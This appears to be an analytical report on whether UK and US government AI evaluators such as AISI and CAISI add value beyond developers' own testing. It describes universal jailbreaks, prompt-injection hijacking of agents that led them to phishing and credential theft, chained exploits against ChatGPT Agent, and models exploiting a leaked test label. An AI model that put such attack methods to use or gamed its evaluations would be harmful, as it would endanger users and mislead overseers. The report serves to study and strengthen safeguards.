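The British criteria are easier to apply as questions. Could the harm be severe or threaten national security? Does the risk depend on the most advanced AI? Would anyone else do the work well without public money? Does the work need secrets or powers that only the state has? The answers below are rough, unofficial judgements.

| Subject | Severe harm? | Depends on advanced AI? | Would others do it? | Needs the state? | Best choice |
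|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons knowledge | Yes | Largely | No | Yes | Government team |
| Resistance to misuse | Yes | Often | Partly | Sometimes | Developers build safeguards, government checks them |
| Alignment theory | Possibly catastrophic | Yes | Too little | No | Grants |
| Bias in hiring tools | Serious for individuals | No | Partly | Sometimes | Regulators and other funders |

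Nuclear weapons are the simplest case because the information needed to judge a model's answers is secret. A private tester without it might mistake harmless nonsense for a danger or miss a detail that would help someone build a weapon. The developer must still build the filter that stops the model from giving such help.

Resistance to misuse is harder to assign to one body. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (February 2025) reports that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks that evade its safeguards. Developers have some commercial reason to fix this, so a government can add more by checking the results across companies than by paying for the fixes.

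For example, AISI worked with other government bodies to write a set of requests for criminal help, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. It reworded them to make a much larger set, gave them to a variety of models and had another AI model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. It tells developers about the gaps it finds so that they can improve their models' training. The early version of the test used only text. It also gave each model a single attempt at each request, so it would not have shown how much help a criminal could get by trying repeatedly.

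Taxpayers risk paying for developers' quality control here, since a company can hire people to write embezzlement questions. AISI's version is easier to defend when it draws on what the police know about real criminals, or when it compares rival models on the same questions.

Alignment theory passes most of the tests but does not clearly meet AISI's last factor. It requires no security clearance, and universities are good at it. One Alignment Project grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of training more predictable. A government-backed body is not best placed to do either project but may be well placed to fund them, so "deliver" has to include funding other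 people.

Even OpenAI has argued that developers will not do enough of this. When it announced its contribution, it said outside teams could explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It also said its money would not influence which projects AISI chose. The contribution shows that governments are not the only possible funders of alignment theory, but the sum is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

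There is a good economic case for publicly funding work on bias in hiring tools, because the applicants these tools reject are not the software companies' customers. Software that marks down older applicants can harm thousands of people, and the employer who bought it may never notice. But AISI is an odd place to spend the money. Simple software can discriminate just as a frontier model can, the harm does not threaten national security, and the most useful evidence is often in employers' own records, which a regulator might have the power to demand but AISI does not.

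### From safety to security

The change of name in February 2025 is a test of whether the government followed its criteria. In UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported technical and social remedies for discrimination, and other officials worked on AI assurance, meaning ways to show that an AI system is trustworthy. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that its focus had been on security from the start.

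The 2023 paper partly conflicts with this account, since it had made bias an early priority. It also partly supports the account, because it named several bodies already studying AI's effects on society, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. If AISI was to do what others did not, the government had a reasonable case for leaving bias to these bodies. They lacked AISI's access to unreleased models, but they could test a model for bias once it was on sale. People can often correct bias after release, whereas an engineered disease is much harder to undo.

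Other evidence points to politics. AISI published its three factors in May 2025, three months after the change of name, so they may have been a justification for a decision that ministers had already made. Kyle told the Munich audience that AISI's staff were not deciding what counted as bias because they were "not politicians", an argument about public controversy rather than the size of the risk. At the same conference, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European governments over free speech. Five months later the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The administration would have welcomed Kyle's wording, but none of this proves that he wanted to please it.

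The government has also applied the test about advanced AI unevenly. When it renamed AISI, it added a team on criminal misuse, whose concerns include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. These images are a terrible problem, and Kyle said that reports of them had quadrupled in a year. But offenders can make them with freely available image generators that are far from the frontier, so this work meets the test no better than work on bias in hiring does. Discrimination in hiring is also illegal in Britain, so the criteria alone do not explain why the government chose one over the other. Ministers evidently thought that the abuse images were more urgent, and many voters would agree.

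While some critics worried about bias, Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, focused on AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She said that frontier models create security risks of their own when armed forces use them, since attackers can exploit their flaws or extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear the models for use before they were ready. She also wanted evaluations kept separate from partnerships with industry.

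The government gave her some reason for concern. On the day it renamed AISI, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the economy. A different unit made that agreement, and Kyle said AISI tested models to understand serious risks. He also promised that the testing would not be a barrier to market access. AISI cannot block a release, so it cannot formally approve one either, but a ministry that wants to buy a model could still treat a mild AISI report as approval.

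AISI's work narrowed less than its new name suggests. The May 2025 agenda still covered manipulation of people by AI and the effects of widespread use on society. Loss of control also stayed in scope, and the Alignment Project started two months later. The main topic AISI dropped was bias. The criteria and the politics happened to support the same decision there, and politics probably explains its timing and tone.

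### Has anyone checked?

No public body appears to have evaluated AISI's choice of projects or compared its grants with its in-house work. The closest is a November 2026 report by the House of Commons committee that covers business and science. It praised AISI's expertise but was mainly about legal powers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also said that Britain had no definitions of unacceptable harm and no thresholds for risk, and that ministers should set them. Until they do, AISI has to decide for itself what counts as severe when it applies the criteria.

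Parliament has looked more closely at related areas. In October 2026 the Public Accounts Committee's *UK could be left on sidelines of global tech race* criticised UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder and a backer of the Alignment Project. The committee wanted it to recover more money when companies profit from research it has paid for. That makes sense for a medical start-up, but the amount recovered would be a poor measure of success for alignment theory or a free tool like Inspect.

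A useful way to evaluate research funding is to find out what happened to the projects that did not get it. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60. An evaluator could ask the teams behind the other 41 whether they found the money elsewhere, did a smaller version or gave up. Their answers would give AISI a rough first estimate of how much of the research it funded would have happened anyway. The estimate would be rough because the reviewers presumably turned down the weaker proposals, which have more trouble finding other funders.

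## What can a government evaluator do that a private one cannot?

A government that wants more testing could pay METR or another private evaluator to do it. To justify employing its own testers, it needs them to offer something it could not buy from a private evaluator. The five main candidates are access to secrets, a common standard for comparing rival companies, tests of models whose makers do not cooperate, a way to pass information between competitors, and early warning for the government itself.

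### Secret knowledge

Testers need classified facts to grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons. The questions are sensitive too, because a good test on weapon design would show a weapon-maker which problems are worth solving. Both the people who write the test and the people who grade it therefore need security clearance.

Merlin Stein and colleagues argue in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) that governments should take a direct part in audits that concern critical risks, need deep access to the model and involve sensitive information. They compare this to aviation and nuclear energy. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), they would leave benchmarks, standard sets of tasks given to many models, to private auditors. Those tests are less sensitive, and there are far more of them.

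No single agency knows all the relevant secrets, so in November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part. The agencies lend experts and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. For example, CAISI can get an unreleased model from a developer, and the Energy Department can supply people who can recognize dangerous answers to nuclear questions.

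CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow for tests in classified settings, where officials can include secret information in a question without sending it to the company's ordinary servers. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the testing will take place in such settings, but NIST wrote only that the agreements support classified testing, so it is unclear how much has been done.

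The best-documented use of secret knowledge is a filter for nuclear conversations, which Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

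NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' chats, so Anthropic created more than 300 prompts to test the classifier, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

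Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. The classifier raised no false alarms on those 80, which is encouraging, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. Almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent, and even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms in every 10,000 of them. Anthropic did find false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real traffic. The classifier flagged some users who were only discussing news from the Middle East, and a further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

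Anthropic's engineers needed only the list to build the filter, and other developers could do the same if NNSA shared it with them. Private organisations already handle nuclear secrets. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories. The nonprofit Battelle, for example, manages Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories in TRAINS (PNNL, 2024). Stein and colleagues would also accept outsiders whom the government appoints. A government could give security clearance to a few of METR's staff and hire them to do the work.

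So the state has to supply the secrets and decide who sees them, but civil servants do not have to run the test. The argument is also weaker outside nuclear weapons. Much of the knowledge relevant to a biological weapon is in published research. AISI set the human baseline for its biology questions using PhD holders and people with similar experience, and SecureBio could hire such people too.

### One yardstick for rival companies

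Developers' system cards are hard to compare, but a government evaluator can test every model on the same tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the results of two years of such testing on more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. The table shows some of the main changes the report describes.

| Task | Best models in 2023 | Best models in 2025 |
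|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for an apprentice | Under 9% | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards copying itself to other computers | Under 5% | Over 60% |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level hacking task, which usually takes a person ten years' experience. The length of the hacking tasks that models could finish was doubling about every eight months. On open-ended biology questions, the best model scored roughly 61%, compared with 38% for human experts. In another study, non-experts planned an experiment to produce a virus, and the odds that their plan was workable were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone.

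AISI found universal jailbreaks, methods of evading safeguards that work for many different harmful requests, in every system it tested. These jailbreaks were getting harder to find, at least for biology. One model took an expert ten minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. But AISI warned that simple, widely known methods still worked on other recent models.

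Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so a customer who buys the most capable model is not necessarily buying a safer one. No developer could have learned this from its own models alone. However, the data came from a public competition that AISI ran with a private company, Gray Swan AI, which weakens the case that only a government could have found this.

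The *Trends Report* was also less useful for choosing between models than it could have been, because AISI did not set out to compare particular models or developers. AISI called the two jailbroken models A and B, so a bank that wants to buy the safer one can learn that safeguards vary but not whose are better.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the *Trends Report* would become a regular publication. AISI does not appear to have issued a second edition, although it has published newer results separately. By spring 2026 it had reported that the length of hacking tasks was doubling every few months. In July it identified the models it compared. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did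 best in a mock attack on a company network, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. This comparison is much closer to what the bank needs, but it only covers hacking.

Companies can also test each other. In 2025 OpenAI ran its tests on two Claude models, Anthropic ran its own on four OpenAI models, and both published the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with little resistance when asked for help with terrorist attacks and biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests of whether they made things up, and that some jailbreaks worked better on them than on OpenAI's models.

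This was more candid than the *Trends Report*, and Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that the companies were not simply trying to make each other look bad. But it was a poor basis for comparing models because each company used different tests, and Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, particularly on tasks that needed outside tools. It also could not cover companies that declined to take part.

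A neutral private tester avoids most of these problems. Artificial Analysis, a private firm, already ranks models from many developers on a single index. AISI and CAISI have an advantage when competing developers give them versions of their models with the safeguards turned off, but developers could give the same versions to a private tester they trusted.

### Models whose makers do not cooperate

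Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release open-weight models, so CAISI can test these models without asking permission, as it did with DeepSeek's.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the September 2025 evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The models differed most in their safeguards. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent will read them, such as in an email. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey the attacker. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole login details in a simulation.

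The 8% figure measures resistance to only one well-known method. It would probably be higher against a determined attacker, since AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it tested, including American ones.

CAISI used a more sophisticated method in its later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains that CAISI ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. CAISI then combined results from many benchmarks using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, as a student would, and each task has a difficulty, δ, as an exam question would. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability increases.

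CAISI converted the models' abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the American frontier.

The gap depended heavily on the benchmark.

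| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (CAISI's unpublished software tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, compiled by CAISI) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model did well on the two benchmarks that other organisations had published, and much worse on the two that CAISI had put together. The model may have seen the public questions in training, or PortBench may test skills it lacks. Either way, a tester with unpublished questions can learn something that the developer's own results don't show. Private groups can write such questions too, and the ARC Prize Foundation supplied another of the restricted test sets that CAISI used.

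One objection is that the American government has a stake in the result. When CAISI published its 2025 findings, Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". One of the tests counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. This is reasonable to measure, but CAISI announced no matching test for official American narratives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening while Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly steady.

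CAISI took the precaution of committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also published the finding, which must have been unwelcome, that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found American models cheaper. Its eight-month estimate is fairly close to other people's.

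| Estimate | Months behind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 to 6 | V4 against the best models |
| AISI | 4 to 7 | Hacking by leading open-weight models |
| Others, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations | About 7 | China against the United States |
| CAISI | About 8 | V4 Pro in five subjects |

DeepSeek's own estimate is the most telling, because the company has reason to make the gap look small and still conceded up to six months in its technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. CAISI's estimate is the highest of the four, which could reflect the suspected slight bias or its use of harder, unpublished tests. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is more disputed. AISI found that open-weight models were catching up at hacking, having been six to ten months behind for most of 2025.

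A joint evaluation is one way to make the result more believable. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but it never achieved the most serious kind, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved this for about half of the flaws.

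Britain has less at stake than the United States in the contest with China, though it is hardly neutral. The result is easier to trust because Carnegie Mellon University created ExploitBench and anyone can use it. A sceptic with enough money for computing time could therefore repeat that part of the test, and a university could have run it in the first place.

### Passing information between competitors

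Suppose one developer discovers a jailbreak that probably works on its rivals' models. Everyone would be safer if the rivals knew, but companies that discuss their unreleased products with each other risk giving away trade secrets and breaking competition law. A government evaluator that has a separate agreement with each company could pass on the warning without revealing whose model had the flaw.

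The legal worry became more concrete in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. OpenAI then disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Within days, four consumers sued, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow down, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need a waiver from competition law.

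A warning about a jailbreak helps customers if all the companies fix the flaw, but an agreement by all of them to delay their products would reduce customers' choice, which is the sort of harm competition law exists to prevent. CAISSI could help with the warning, but it has no power to legalize an agreement to delay, and passing messages through an official would not make the agreement lawful either.

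Companies already share some security information without going through a government. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three developers exchange signs of distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which can reproduce much of its ability at a lower cost. The developers were following the practice in cybersecurity, where firms regularly share details of attacks. But they have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against copying, and may be slower to share a flaw that embarrasses them.

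The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch an AI safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. Smaller developers might reasonably trust a government more than a body that their largest competitors control.

Public examples of AISI or CAISI passing one company's discovery to another are hard to find, although neither would have much reason to publicize one. The nuclear classifier comes close. The government supplied the secret list, and Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, a private body, so that other developers could work with NNSA on their own filters.

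### Warning the state

A government needs to know what models can do before criminals and hostile states can use them. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies until the *Trends Report*. Most of its early work therefore went to people who could act on it, and the public saw little.

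When a frontier model becomes able to carry out a new kind of attack, its developer's safeguards may hold most criminals back for a while. That protection ends when an open-weight model with the same ability appears, since users can remove its safeguards. AISI calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". If it lasts four to seven months, an attack that a frontier model can first carry out in January will be available to anyone between May and August. Hospitals and power companies would have until then to repair their systems, compared with six to ten months in 2025.

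The Kimi K3 evaluation was a warning of this kind. AISI and CAISI published it a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, which would let anyone download the model. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result was mainly relevant to small organisations with weak security.

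Governments also get warnings from companies, such as Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview. But a company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model, so a minister needs the claim checked by someone with nothing to sell. AISI can do that and then ask the intelligence agencies whether hostile states are trying the same attack. METR could check the claim, but it could not see the intelligence. Neither can order a ministry to update its software, but AISI works in the same government as the people who can.

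Officials may ignore an evaluator even when it is part of the government. In October 2026 a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move CAISSI's senior staff, CNA reports. In November the centre had no permanent head and was publishing no reports, according to Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026). It may still be briefing the White House privately. Hospitals and small companies usually learn about new threats from published reports, so private briefings would not help them unless another agency passed the warnings on.

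### Which would be hardest to replace?

The ranking below is a judgement about who else could do each job, and not about which matters most.

| Rank | Advantage | Who else could provide it? | How hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secret knowledge | Cleared contractors, but only with the state's secrets | Very hard |
| 2 | Warning the state | Developers and private evaluators, in part | Hard |
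| 3 | One yardstick | Private testers, if rival developers trust them | Moderately hard |
| 4 | Channel between competitors | The Frontier Model Forum or a similar body | Fairly easy |
| 5 | Tests of uncooperative makers' models | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | Easy, if someone pays |

Secret knowledge ranks above warning because a private group can send a warning, but it cannot grade a classified test until the government lets it see the answers. The order of the middle two is less certain. If the September lawsuit deters developers from talking to each other, a government channel will become harder to replace and should then rank above the yardstick.

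Governments still have reason to pay for tests of Chinese models, even though this work ranks last, because competitors have little incentive to run them. But a university could do the testing, and its findings would be harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

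## Do government tests only repeat what developers already know?

Developers test their own models heavily, so a government team may have little left to find. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it used automated attackers to search for jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one measured part of this search took about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, or almost 23 years on a single chip. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal rules behind its safeguards, which helped them see why an attack had failed. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks too. SecureBio tested Astra's knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking.

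A government team testing a model usually knows it less well than the developer does. If the team repeats the tests that everyone else has run, it will probably get the same answers, and taxpayers will have paid for something the developer already knew. The developer's engineers also have to spend time setting up access and answering questions. The money might do more good if it funded alignment theory.

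The objection that government tests only repeat what developers already know is a good one against duplication, which adds no information, but a poor one against replication, which repeats work to check the result. The same test can be either. If OpenAI has run a simple test twice and got the same score, it learns almost nothing from a third run. But a third run by someone else could be well worth paying for if a minister has only the developer's word for what the model can do.

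Developers also make mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly. In one of its biology tests, models had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some unfinished versions of its models learned this from a label that someone had left in the test's software. OpenAI caught both errors itself, but a careful outsider could have caught them too.

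Repeating a test will not reveal every error. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws that AISI and CAISI had given Kimi K3. OpenAI thinks Astra's score may be too high because the model had probably come across some of the flaws in training. If so, a government that ran ExploitBench again would get the same inflated score. It would need a different test to find out how well Astra attacks systems it has never seen.

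### How much can a second team find?

Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws and its developer's tests catch 80 of them. The government then has an equally good second team test the model. If the two teams' errors are independent, the second team will still catch 80% of the 20 flaws the developer missed, leaving 4. But if it has exactly the same blind spots as the developer, it will catch none of those 20.

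A weaker team can therefore be more useful than a stronger one. If the developer misses 20% of flaws and the weaker team independently misses half, 10% of flaws (20% × 50%) get past both. The table shows two more cases.

| Second team | Flaws it catches out of 100 | New flaws it finds | Flaws that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good, same blind spots | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| As good, similar blind spots | 80 | 5 | 15 |
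| Weaker, independent | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Specialist in what the developer does badly | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| As good, independent | 80 | 16 | 4 |

The share of flaws that remains is the share the developer misses, multiplied by the fraction of those that the second team also misses. The second team's overall score is not part of this calculation. The specialist in the table finds far fewer flaws than the developer, but it leaves only one more flaw undetected than the best team does.

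Government tests are unlikely to be fully independent of developers' own tests, because testers read the same research on jailbreaks, some of AISI's staff came from technology companies, and a flaw that is hard for one team to find is often hard for another. Private testers may also have found many of the flaws the developer missed. If four private firms in turn had each caught half of the remaining flaws, they would have reduced the developer's 20 missed flaws to about one before the government began testing. A government team therefore has to differ from those firms as well as from the developer.

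OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it builds safeguards. It trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from the filters that check their answers, to "decorrelate" the two. A request that gets past the model is then less likely to get past the filter. A government can likewise hire testers with different backgrounds, or write its own tests instead of borrowing the developer's.

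### The flaws of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that CAISI and AISI had found in their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers one project with each institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both institutes' work on its classifiers, the filters that spot and block jailbreaks.

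| What they tested | Access | What they found | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's security (CAISI) | Early access, then the released product | Two new flaws | Fixed both within one business day |
| Biology safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (AISI) | Unreleased safeguards, models with fewer guardrails, internal policies | More than a dozen reported weaknesses | Product settings, enforcement and filters |
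| Anthropic's classifiers (both) | Early versions, design documents, the filters' live scores | Several kinds of weakness, no total given | Several patches and one redesign |

ChatGPT Agent uses its own computer to carry out tasks for a user. In some circumstances, two flaws in ChatGPT Agent could have let a skilled attacker take control of that computer and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

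CAISI's test of OpenAI's product is the clearest published case of a government team finding something new. The team attacked the released product, so OpenAI had presumably finished its pre-launch tests without finding these flaws. CAISI's team had expertise in both ordinary software and AI models, the kind of difference that makes a second team more likely to find something new. A software specialist might have stopped at CAISI's first conclusion, and a specialist in AI models might never have found the software flaws.

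AISI worked differently with OpenAI. It attacked a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the prototype, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly every week. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Some of AISI's reports described settings that let harmful material through unchecked.

By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. A universal jailbreak that evaded all of them now required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before the attack was ready.

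OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would not have had AISI's advantages. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. A criminal would have struggled to find some of the weaknesses, so those were less dangerous than the number of reports suggests. But AISI still gave OpenAI things to fix, even though OpenAI's own staff had the same advantages and OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biology safeguards.

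Anthropic patched most of the weaknesses in its classifiers one at a time, but one universal jailbreak exposed a more general problem, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. This finding may have been more useful than several small ones, since a redesign can also remove flaws that nobody has found yet. The government testers also built software that improved attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

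The duplication objection applies to AISI and CAISI as much as to AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic did not say which institute found what, so readers cannot tell how much the second government's testing added to the first's.

Anthropic also pays members of the public who report flaws. It has found that the public sends in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws that take deep technical knowledge to spot. If so, the two groups miss different flaws and Anthropic needs both, but the experts would not have to work for a government.

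AISI was still breaking safeguards in 2026. The Indian Express reports that AISI's testers got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice after about six hours of trying.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a partial confirmation

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its testers had found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown software flaws when told to, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. AISI published its results six days after the announcement.

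AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack also used in the later Kimi K3 test. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

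AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models. But it used practice systems with weaknesses built into them, while Anthropic's most alarming claim was about unknown flaws in real software. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that AISI's analysis backs up Anthropic's claim that the model is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities.

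AISI also noted that, as in the Kimi K3 test, nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. The model failed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

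Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that AISI had been running the same hacking tests since 2023. AISI could therefore compare Mythos Preview directly with older and competing models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* treats AISI's later result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as further evidence that several developers' models were improving at hacking at about the same time.

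In February, AISI had estimated that the hacking ability of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded that trend. Anthropic could restrict access to its model, but the government now knew that this would not keep such abilities from spreading for long.

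Part of AISI's April result was soon out of date. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Repeating a test on a new version of a model is not duplication when results can change within weeks.

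### GPT-6 Astra: a confirmation and a disagreement

In OpenAI's risk ratings for hacking, the level above High is Critical. A model is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only the general goal. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the standard, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

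OpenAI's main evidence came from two experiments on widely used, well-defended software. Its experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the other experiment, it took control of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI did not name the products because their makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. That was sensible, but it meant outsiders could not check the results.

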